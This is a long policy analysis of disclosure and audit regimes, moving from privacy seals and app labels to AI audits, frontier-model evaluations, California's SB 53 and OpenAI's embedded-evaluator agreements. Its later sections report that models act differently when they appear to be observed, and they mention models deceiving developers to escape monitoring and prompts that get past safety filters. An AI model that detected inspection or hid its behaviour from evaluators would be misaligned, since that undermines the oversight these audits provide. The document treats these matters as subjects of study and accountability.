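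This result can arise even if the seal makes no one less honest. A well-known shop gains little from a seal because customers already trust it, while a dubious site gains a lot. Suppose there are 970 honest sites and 30 dishonest ones, and 10 per cent of the honest sites and 20 per cent of the dishonest ones apply. The issuer then receives applications from 97 honest sites and 6 dishonest ones. How much a visitor can infer from the seal depends on how many of those six the issuer rejects.

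| Dishonest applicants rejected | Dishonest share of sites with the seal | Dishonest share of sites without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 6 | 5.8% | 2.7% |
| 3 of 6 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 5 of 6 | 1.0% | 3.2% |

If the issuer does no checks, a site with the seal is more likely to be dishonest than a site without it. If the issuer catches half of the dishonest applicants, the seal tells users nothing, and only stricter checks make it evidence of honesty. BBBOnline, a competing scheme with somewhat tougher requirements, did better in Edelman's comparison.

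TRUSTe disputed Edelman's method. It said SiteAdvisor was a monitoring tool, not an authority on privacy, and sometimes erred on the side of calling a site untrustworthy. Two of the four sites Edelman had singled out were no longer in TRUSTe's programme, and a third was on its list by mistake. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. A site can also follow its privacy policy and still send unwanted email, so the two schemes measured partly different things. But TRUSTe conceded the weakness Edelman had described, saying it would "err on the side of rating companies as trustworthy".

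Edelman (2006) blamed the way issuers were paid. They earned a fee for each certificate and nothing for a refusal, much like auditors whose clients choose and pay them. The FTC gave his criticism some support in 2014, when it alleged that TRUSTe had skipped its promised annual check of certified sites more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 to settle.

### What does a SOC 2 report attest?

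Businesses that buy online services now often ask for a SOC 2 report. An accounting firm writes it, following criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The service provider describes its system and the controls that protect it, such as removing workers' access on the day they leave. The accountants give an opinion on whether those controls meet the criteria. A Type 1 report covers how the controls were designed on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months, and lists the tests and any failures.

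A buyer who checks only that a report exists may miss its limits. The report contains no assurance that the product is free of security flaws or that nobody will break in. The provider chooses which systems the report covers, and security is the only compulsory topic, so a report may omit privacy altogether. The accountants usually test samples, and their opinion covers only the period they examined, so it would not apply to a product the provider rebuilt the following week.

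The provider also hires the accountants, and no one routinely carries out unannounced backchecks like those in Gujarat. Most SOC 2 reports are confidential, so an outsider can't easily compare providers with good reports against those without, as Edelman did for privacy seals.

Under a similar scheme for card payments, assessors certified in September 2013 that the American retailer Target met the payment card industry's security standard. Two months later, criminals began stealing card details from its tills, eventually taking about 40 million card numbers. The case shows that a company can have a serious weakness only weeks after being certified. It doesn't show that the standard was useless, because compliant shops may still suffer fewer thefts than others.

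### How accurate are app privacy labels?

Since December 2020, Apple's App Store has displayed a label on each app's page that lists the personal data the app collects. Google introduced similar labels for Android apps in 2022. Developers fill in the labels themselves, and neither company vouches for every answer.

In *Goodbye Tracking?* (2022), Konrad Kollnig and colleagues tested some of the claims by studying 1,759 iPhone apps. About 22 per cent of the apps were labelled as collecting no data. Of these, 80 per cent contained at least one tracking library, and 69 per cent contacted a known tracking company when the researchers first opened them. The second figure is stronger evidence against the labels, because an unused library might do no harm. The labels were still slightly informative, because apps labelled as collecting data contacted trackers even more often.

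In *See No Evil* (2023), Mozilla compared the Android labels of 40 popular apps with the apps' privacy policies and found discrepancies in nearly 80 per cent. Google objected that a company's privacy policy may cover many products, whereas a label covers one app. A mismatch also doesn't show which document is wrong.

Some false labels are honest mistakes. Tianshi Li and colleagues (2022) watched 12 iPhone developers fill in labels for their own apps, and found that the developers misunderstood Apple's definitions or did not know what data their apps collected through other companies' code. The theory of unravelling assumes that a firm knows its own quality, but many app developers evidently do not.

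### From voluntary schemes to European law

The European Union has decided that publicity and voluntary certificates are not enough. Its Cyber Resilience Act, a regulation from 2024, covers most hardware and software products that can connect to a device or network. Its reporting duties apply from 11 September 2026, including to products already on sale. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must:

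1. send an early warning within 24 hours to a national cybersecurity team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency
2. send a fuller notice within 72 hours
3. send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

Severe security incidents follow the same first two steps, with a final report due a month after the second. The manufacturer must also tell affected users. The detailed reports go to the authorities first, so the law avoids publishing an unpatched flaw to everyone at once. This arrangement resembles the kind of notice that worked best in Kesari's study, although he measured identity theft, not product security.

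The rest of the Act applies from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to design products securely and provide security updates for at least five years, unless people will use the product for less time. Most can assess their own products, but some riskier types, such as firewalls, can require an outside assessment. Authorities will be able to order unsafe products off the market, and fines for breaking the main duties can reach €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act has no general requirement for approval before sale, and it does not cover many purely online services.

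A separate law, the EU's new Product Liability Directive, covers compensation. It replaces a 1985 directive that did not clearly cover software, and it treats software as a product whether people install it or use it online. Someone injured by a defective program can claim compensation without proving negligence, and the licence cannot exclude the claim. A vendor may also be liable for failing to supply a security update needed for safety. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it applies to products put on the market after that date.

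Under the directive, a claimant normally has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, which could be very difficult with complicated software. A court can therefore order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. But only individuals can claim, and only for injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of personal data files. The directive does not cover purely financial losses or violations of privacy, so a customer whose bank details leak would usually have to rely on data protection law.

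## What have disclosure and audits of AI achieved so far?

Software vendors tend to repair flaws faster when someone publishes them. In 2018 researchers similarly published flaws in AI products that analyse faces, and the companies they named made large improvements within months. Later disclosure and audits of AI have achieved much less.

### Naming companies whose face analysis failed

In February 2018, Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at MIT, and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, an audit of programs from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They tested the programs on 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, sorted by gender and skin tone. The programs misclassified at most 0.8 per cent of the lighter-skinned men, but between 21 and 35 per cent of the darker-skinned women. Each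 company's overall accuracy looked respectable, so a customer who saw only that figure would have missed the problem.

The auditors told the companies their findings before publishing them, much as a security researcher privately notifies a vendor of a flaw. Raji and Buolamwini then repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019).

| Company | Named in the first audit | Errors on darker-skinned women, first audit | Same group, August 2018 | All faces, August 2018 |
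|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |

All three companies named in the audit released new versions of their systems within seven months. Accuracy improved most for darker-skinned women, the group singled out in the audit. In August 2018, Amazon and Kairos, which were not named in that audit, had error rates for these women close to those it had found for the three named companies.

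The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is limited because nobody had tested them on these photographs before. They may also have been improving, from a worse starting point. IBM said that it was already working on a new version when it heard about the audit. A company could also have tuned its program to do well on formal portraits of politicians, like those in the test, without improving as much on other photographs. Five companies are too few to settle any of this statistically. Still, three rivals all made their largest improvement in the area where a public test had just embarrassed them, and the publicity probably had something to do with it.

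Amazon disputed the results, arguing that the test used an outdated version of its product and did not measure how well it identified people. In June 2020 Amazon suspended police use of its face recognition for a year, and it later extended the suspension. IBM left the general face-recognition business the same week, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police departments until there was a national law. The audits had helped to make face recognition controversial, but the companies announced these decisions during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, so the decisions can't be credited to the audits alone.

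The companies' later decisions also concerned more than accuracy. A program that recognises everyone equally well is a more effective tool for surveillance, and a city cannot decide from an audit of error rates whether its police should have it. The Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, lists among its research a proposal for a federal office, inspired by the FDA, that would sort face-recognition products into categories.

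*Gender Shades* became the standard example of an audit that worked, but it remained unusual. In *Actionable Auditing Revisited*, Raji and Buolamwini (2023) wrote that researchers were still struggling to understand what such audits achieve in practice.

### New York City's law on hiring tools

The *Gender Shades* team chose what to audit, whereas New York City requires employers to arrange their own audits. Its Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks people for a job or promotion. Employers may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. They must also post a summary of the audit on their websites and tell candidates in the city that they use the tool.

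The auditor's main task is to calculate an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest. If a tool passes 25 per cent of the men who apply and 20 per cent of the women, the ratio for women is 0.8. Auditors must calculate ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. They do not have to assess age or disability.

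The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can post a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, though it may be liable for the result under other discrimination laws. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the city's rules also do not specify how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. An employer without enough data of its own can sometimes rely on an audit that uses other employers' applicants, who may be quite unlike its own.

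The auditor is not allowed to have a financial interest in the employer or the tool's vendor, but one of them normally pays for the audit. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) list data reliability among the problems they met when they analysed audits done under the law. They work for a company that sells software for complying with the law, so they have an interest in more thorough audits, but they also know the audits well.

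Few audits appeared. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of nineteen in the law's first six months. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13.

Wright and colleagues could not determine whether any of the roughly 95 per cent of employers with no audit on their websites were breaking the law. Such an employer might be in breach, might not use an automated tool, or might use one but have decided that the law does not apply. Outsiders cannot tell these three cases apart, and Wright and colleagues called the result "null compliance". The city's rules cover a tool only if it replaces human judgement or carries more weight than anything else in the decision. Employers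 judge for themselves whether the law applies and do not have to explain their conclusion to anyone.

An employer with a poor ratio also had good reason to stay silent. Posting the audit might give evidence to a rejected applicant's lawyer. Penalties for not posting it started at $500, according to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), and applied only if the city noticed. Unravelling could not work here, because applicants did not know which silent employers had anything to disclose.

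The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, had similar trouble. In December 2025 New York State's comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published a review of its work. The department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found 17 possible cases among the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The department had particular difficulty when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to a statement from the comptroller's office reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

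The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* lists incomplete records, inconsistent handling of complaints and little effort to look for breaches that nobody had complained about. The department agreed to most of the recommendations, so enforcement may improve. The 17 cases were only potential breaches, and neither the comptroller nor Wright and colleagues measured whether hiring had become fairer. The law has therefore failed at an earlier stage than the Los Angeles restaurant grades, which restaurants did display in their windows.

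### Are AI developers becoming more transparent?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores the companies behind large general-purpose AI models, such as those that run ChatGPT, on how much they disclose. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, mostly at Stanford University, launched it in October 2023. A company earns a point for each of 100 indicators on which it discloses enough. The indicators cover what goes into a model (such as data, labour and computing power), the model itself, and how people use it. The researchers wanted to track whether the industry was becoming more or less open, but they also planned to change the indicators as the technology changed, which makes scores harder to compare over time (*The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2023).

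| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | How the method changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | Researchers searched for public information |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | Companies submitted reports on the same 100 indicators |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 | Researchers revised the indicators and added companies |

The 21-point rise in 2024 came partly from new disclosures. Companies published information on an average of 16.6 indicators that they had not disclosed before, apparently because the index's researchers asked them to. But *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) also reports that the researchers contacted 19 developers and only 14 sent reports and received scores. The other five were probably less open. If they had each scored 20, the average would have been 48.

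*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) describes the fall in the average score from 58 to 40 as a deterioration. That may well be right, but the averages can't establish it, because the new edition asked for more about how companies acquire data and monitor the use of their models, and it scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. With so few companies, one company's score can also move the average a good deal. IBM's 95 raised it by more than four points, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Convincing evidence of a trend would require the same companies and the same indicators in every edition.

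Comparing companies within a single edition is more reliable. In 2025 the five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading developers, all finished around the middle. The index's researchers suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one. Companies often published their models' test results but said less about the methods, or about whether the test questions were in the training data. Without this information, outsiders cannot easily check the results.

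A high score also does not mean that a model is safe, because a company could earn points by disclosing that it had done very little about a risk.

Developers appear to have since disclosed more about safety in particular. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller safety frameworks, which explain how they will manage severe risks. They did so as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached, so the law may have influenced them more than any ranking did. The institute also says that the frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions.

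### What happens after an outside evaluation?

Outsiders also test the models directly. In these third-party evaluations, a government institute, university or specialist organisation might check whether a model will help someone plan an attack, or whether it deceives its users. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler published in November 2026, is the broadest attempt so far to find out what companies did about the results.

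They collected evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026 and narrowed the findings in stages:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Evaluation reports | 449 |
| Distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings that could pose a credible safety hazard | 211 |
| Those that also met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Those without a specific and proportionate public response from the company | 154 |

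Each of the 211 findings had to be empirical and concern a model or developer that readers could identify. Casper and his co-workers used the developers' own public safety frameworks to judge what could pose a credible hazard, which makes it harder for a company to dismiss the hazards as trivial. They also fixed the criteria for significant risk in advance, so they could not adjust them after seeing how companies had behaved.

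A company's response counted only if it was a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document the mitigation publicly and explicitly attribute it to the finding. Suppose an institute reports that a certain kind of prompt gets past a model's safety filter. The response counts if the company announces that it has rebuilt the filter because of the report. Saying only that it takes safety seriously doesn't count, and neither does rebuilding the filter without telling anyone or announcing a better filter without mentioning the institute.

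By this standard, companies responded to 25 of the 179 significant findings, or 14 per cent. Policymakers visibly took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one of these cases involved binding action.

The study's main limit is that it cannot count repairs that companies did not disclose, sometimes for good reason. Announcing that a filter now blocks a particular trick may encourage attackers to try it on a competitor's model. A company may also fix a fault that an evaluator reported privately before a model's release, without publishing an account. If companies privately fixed half of the 154 findings, they would have dealt with 57 per cent of the significant findings, not 14 per cent. To reach 90 per cent, they would have had to fix about 136 of the 154 privately, which seems unlikely.

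The definition may also exclude some real responses. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) takes account of changes that METR, a non-profit evaluator, expected Anthropic to make to a report on its models' risks. METR also recommended that Anthropic survey more of its staff about how they use its models and offer finer-grained answer options. A better survey would be a sensible response, but the definition would exclude it because it is not a model change, safeguard or restriction. Companies also had very little time to respond publicly to the reports from the summer of 2026. Finally, a single weakness could produce several findings if different evaluators came across it.

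The study rightly concludes only that there is limited public evidence of developers responding consistently in a way that others can attribute and verify. It does not show that developers ignore 86 per cent of serious warnings.

Some companies do fix flaws that outsiders report. In September 2025 OpenAI said it had fixed two security flaws in its ChatGPT Agent within one business day of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reporting them. That appears to be the kind of statement the study looked for, and publishing it does not seem to have harmed OpenAI. Developers also reply when a government body asks them to. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), four developers sent written responses to covert tests of their safeguards by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. But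 the detailed findings did not identify which platform had failed in which way, so outsiders will struggle to tell whether each company has fixed its faults.

### How strong is the evaluators' position?

Developers tend to describe outside evaluation as a source of evidence. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists the purposes of such testing as validating safety claims, protecting against blind spots and making risks more transparent. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) recommends third-party assessments "where appropriate". An evaluator in this role can tell a company that its safeguard does not work, but cannot make the company build a better one.

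Outsiders also do a minority of the testing. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced the 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents that developers publish about new models. Developers had carried out 68 per cent of them internally. The same few outside organisations appeared repeatedly, and developers funded some of the organisations that evaluated them. An evaluator that wants early access to the next model has a reason to soften its criticism, similar to that of an auditor paid by the factory it audits in Gujarat, although the relationship is not always as direct.

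NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided relationship in which evaluators work without uniform rules. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) concludes that AI receives less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains.

The results can be hard to interpret. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI, told NPR that it was very difficult to learn much from a test beyond the specific setting in which it took place. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. A company that doesn't act on an adverse finding may therefore honestly believe that the evaluator measured the wrong thing. But unless it says so publicly, outsiders can't judge whether it is right.

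AI auditors face a further difficulty that pollution auditors do not. In August 2026 researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, reported that models behaved differently on the same task depending on who they appeared to be talking to. The effect was small on average, but models tended to give more cautious answers to someone presented as an employee of an AI laboratory. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones do not.

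Unannounced backchecks may work less well on AI models than on chimneys, because a model may be able to detect that it is being inspected. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample what models do when they seem unaware of being observed. Steinhardt objects that sampling ordinary use does not reveal new problems before they happen. Auditors probably need both this sampling and a way to find problems in advance, and the developer controls the access that both require. In September Anthropic's chief executive proposed embedding evaluators inside the company, but it is disputed whether they would be independent enough.

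### Who could see the result, and who could demand a fix?

| Case | Who could see the result | Who could demand a fix |
|---|---|---|
| Face-analysis audit | Anyone, with companies named | Nobody, though customers could leave |
| New York City's hiring law | Anyone, if the employer posted its audit | The city, for a missing audit or notice but not for a poor ratio |
| Transparency Index | Anyone, with companies named | Nobody |
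| Evaluations of frontier models | Anyone, if the evaluator published | Rarely anyone, with one binding action recorded |

Face analysis is the only one of these cases with a measured improvement in the product, even though no authority could compel the companies to act. The fault was unusually well suited to publicity because each company had a single embarrassing number that its rivals could beat, and it could lower that number by training on more varied photographs, which also made the product better. Publicity is likely to be much less effective when fixing a problem could harm the company. Disclosing training data may invite copyright claims, and adding a stricter safeguard may annoy paying customers or delay a release.

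New York's regulator could issue fines, but it largely relied on employers to reveal that the law applied to them. The city could find more of these employers by asking vendors of hiring tools for their customer lists, just as a tax office checks a worker's income against the employer's records.

For the face-analysis audit, Raji and Buolamwini also ran the same photographs through IBM's and Microsoft's new versions and counted the errors, so they did not need either company to announce a fix. The Belfer Center study had to rely on what companies chose to publish, so it could not show whether a company that announced nothing had fixed the problem. Evaluators could repeat more of the tests that models failed a few months later, but they would need new versions of those tests, because a company might have trained its model to pass the originals.

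Financial regulation can let companies fix problems confidentially without taking their word that the problems are fixed. When the PCAOB criticises an audit firm's quality controls, it keeps the criticism confidential for twelve months, then publishes it if the firm has not satisfied the PCAOB by then. A similar rule for AI would let developers fix a dangerous flaw confidentially, but would require someone other than the developer to agree that the flaw was gone.

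## What must AI developers now disclose, and who can enforce it?

California's main AI safety law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), requires the largest developers to publish their own safety rules and lets the state fine those that break them. Most of the law took effect on 1 January 2026. It does not require an outsider to confirm that a developer has fixed a dangerous flaw.

### Why did California let developers write their own rules?

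In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier AI safety bill and asked three experts how California should proceed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". Bommasani, Singer and colleagues reasoned that the industry's expertise was worth using, so developers should publish information about their systems and how they manage risk. But outsiders need ways to check that information, so the report also recommended independent evaluations, legal protection for employees who report problems, and a system for collecting reports of harm after a model's release.

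Rishi Bommasani also led the Transparency Index, and Daniel Ho, who had re-examined the Los Angeles restaurant grades, was one of the report's senior advisers. The report did not endorse any particular bill, but it argued that lawmakers should consider predictions, simulations and the history of other industries as well as harm that has already happened, because some harms from AI could be irreversible. Orrell, Thierer and Meserole, by contrast, wanted lawmakers to wait for actual problems.

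Verification helps only if someone acts on the findings. Bommasani and colleagues suggested that regulators might already have the legal power to address some of the risks that incident reports reveal, and that the state should look for gaps in those powers.

### What does SB 53 require?

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on developers of such models with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must do the following:

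- **Publish a framework.** This explains how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, meaning roughly that its model could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.
- **Publish a transparency report with each new model.** The report covers the model's intended uses, summarises the developer's risk assessments and describes how far outside evaluators took part.
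- **Report critical safety incidents.** The California Office of Emergency Services must hear within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.
- **Send confidential risk summaries.** These go to the same office, normally every three months, and cover catastrophic risks from the developer's internal use of its models.
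- **Protect whistleblowers.** The developer may not punish safety staff who report a serious danger, and it must give them an anonymous way to do so internally.

The law firm Jenner & Block notes that SB 53 focuses on AI development, while many other AI laws focus on later uses. For example, the confidential summaries concern models that the public may never see.

Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties, which reach $1 million per violation. A developer can be fined for failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident, making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, or not following its own framework. For the smallest company above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, and for the leading developers it is a far smaller share.

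The duty to follow the framework makes a company's promises legally binding, but the company decides what to promise. It is much harder to show that a developer has broken a commitment to "appropriate testing" than one that names a test and a pass mark. This problem arose within weeks. Fortune (2026) reported a watchdog group's claim that OpenAI had broken both SB 53 and its own commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The dispute was over whether OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for any model with strong hacking abilities, or only for one that could also work alone for long periods. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied.

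The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can count without an injury, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. If a developer lost control of a model and the model broke into another company's computers, the developer could therefore still argue that it had nothing to report.

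*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment review (Ziosi et al., November 2026), defends California's SB 53 as a first step that produces evidence for later laws. It calls on the state to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. California also has to decide which companies the rules should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and which incident reports deserve attention first. The review argues that the state needs better evaluators and a plan for AI that fully automates AI research, which might accelerate progress beyond what the current reporting system can handle.

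Independence is difficult because the field is small. One of the review's writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. Another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped lead the original California report and now works at Anthropic.

### How do other laws compare?

SB 53 has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. Two California bills instead focused on the people who do the checking. The European Union regulates general-purpose models through its AI Act, with the strictest rules for models it considers a systemic risk.

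| Measure | Duty | Verifier | Sanction | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | January 2027 |
| Illinois's audit rule | Undergo an audit every year | An outside auditor | Enforcement by the state | 2028 |
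| California's SB 813, as introduced | None, but developers could seek certification | Private bodies that the attorney general approves | Loss of certification and its legal benefits | Introduced in 2025 |
| California's AB 1405, as introduced | AI auditors must join a state register | The state agency that keeps the register | The state collects complaints about auditors | Introduced in 2025 |
| EU AI Act, for models with systemic risk | Test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and removal from the market | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |

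Illinois fills a gap in SB 53 by requiring outside audits. SB 53 makes developers disclose how they used outside evaluators but does not require them to use any. If developers choose and pay the auditors in Illinois, those auditors will have the same conflict of interest as auditors in Gujarat had before its reforms, and the state may need a body like the PCAOB to inspect them.

SB 813 would have rewarded developers for inviting scrutiny, instead of threatening them, by giving certified developers more protection in some lawsuits over injuries. But private certifiers competing for business might have been as lenient as the issuers of privacy seals, unless the state noticed and withdrew its approval. With AB 1405's register, the state would at least have known who was auditing AI and where to send complaints.

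The European Commission has the broadest powers in the table. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw the model. It presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold. There is little evidence yet of how the Commission will use its enforcement powers, because they are only a few months old and models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

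### What did companies promise the White House?

At the end of September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The Accord sets no penalty for a company that breaks it.

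On 3 December officials met representatives of the signatories, which the White House listed as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* quotes the White House's statement, which set two deadlines. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety", and announce how it will introduce internal controls. Among other things, these controls should stop models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways". By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for the controls, and will "aim" to have had an independent committee of each board meet to review compliance.

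The companies therefore have to hire auditors a month before they have to settle the minimum standards. An auditor can begin by learning how a company works, but needs a standard before giving an opinion on whether the company's controls are good enough. TNOnline's *EUA*, a Brazilian report on the same statement, adds that the companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum and that they stressed the need for auditing standards. If the industry's own forum writes those standards, developers will have chosen both their auditors and the standards those auditors apply.

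### Who controls the embedded evaluators?

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer's offices and sees systems that outsiders normally cannot. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to admit such evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that OpenAI would also give them "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations and presented them as part of its commitments under the Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

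The four have different jobs. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to look for signs that models secretly work against their developers' intentions. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the quality of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly advise OpenAI's researchers and will also publish some findings.

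#### Choice and payment

OpenAI chose all four organisations. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed account of the terms. OpenAI must approve each member of the Transluce team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce and its staff take no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and desks.

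Transluce received no fee, which removes the most obvious source of pressure. But it still has some reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, because it hopes to return in early 2027 for a more complete assessment with broader access, and the two have not finalised the details.

Goodfire's independence looks weaker. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi thinks Goodfire's role resembles contract work for OpenAI. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

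#### What they may see

OpenAI says the evaluators will get some of the resources its own researchers use, such as source code, training data and versions of a model saved during training. But each agreement sets its own limits. Transluce will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with the models' raw written reasoning and selected tests. It says this access is not comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce plans to publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

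METR proposed a broad survey of how models might misbehave, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed assessment is narrower. Even so, the new arrangements give evaluators much more time than they had to investigate the summer's attack on Hugging Face. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three outside researchers had a total of six days on site for that investigation. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

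#### Whom they may interview

Apollo may speak to employees whom OpenAI has approved, and can suggest others. If someone OpenAI has not approved approaches an Apollo evaluator, Apollo must inform OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This requirement is unlikely to reassure employees who have damaging information about the company.

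Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from an employee unless it confirms the fact independently or OpenAI formally attests that it is true. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so publicly. SB 53 offers limited help here because its whistleblower protection covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and responsible people inside the company, but not to outside evaluators.

#### What OpenAI may redact

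Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can read it in advance and ask Transluce to remove trade secrets and other non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full version goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take complaints to that committee.

The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious limitation. If Transluce finds that OpenAI's tests work well on released models but badly on a newer internal one, it can publish only the result for the released models.

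Apollo's terms usefully bar OpenAI from withholding information merely because it is unfavourable, though OpenAI may still withhold it because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work as essential. That right should make it harder for OpenAI to present a narrow assessment as a broad endorsement, but it doesn't let anyone see the missing evidence.

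### Are the critics right?

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where an evaluator might find a problem that nobody had thought to mention. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, argues that a company with this much say over an investigation cannot call it independent. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently fired, recalls asking colleagues why they were haggling over access that Altman had already promised. All three regard the programme as a retreat from that promise.

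OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and that it has a process for confirming what evaluators learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving evaluators access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

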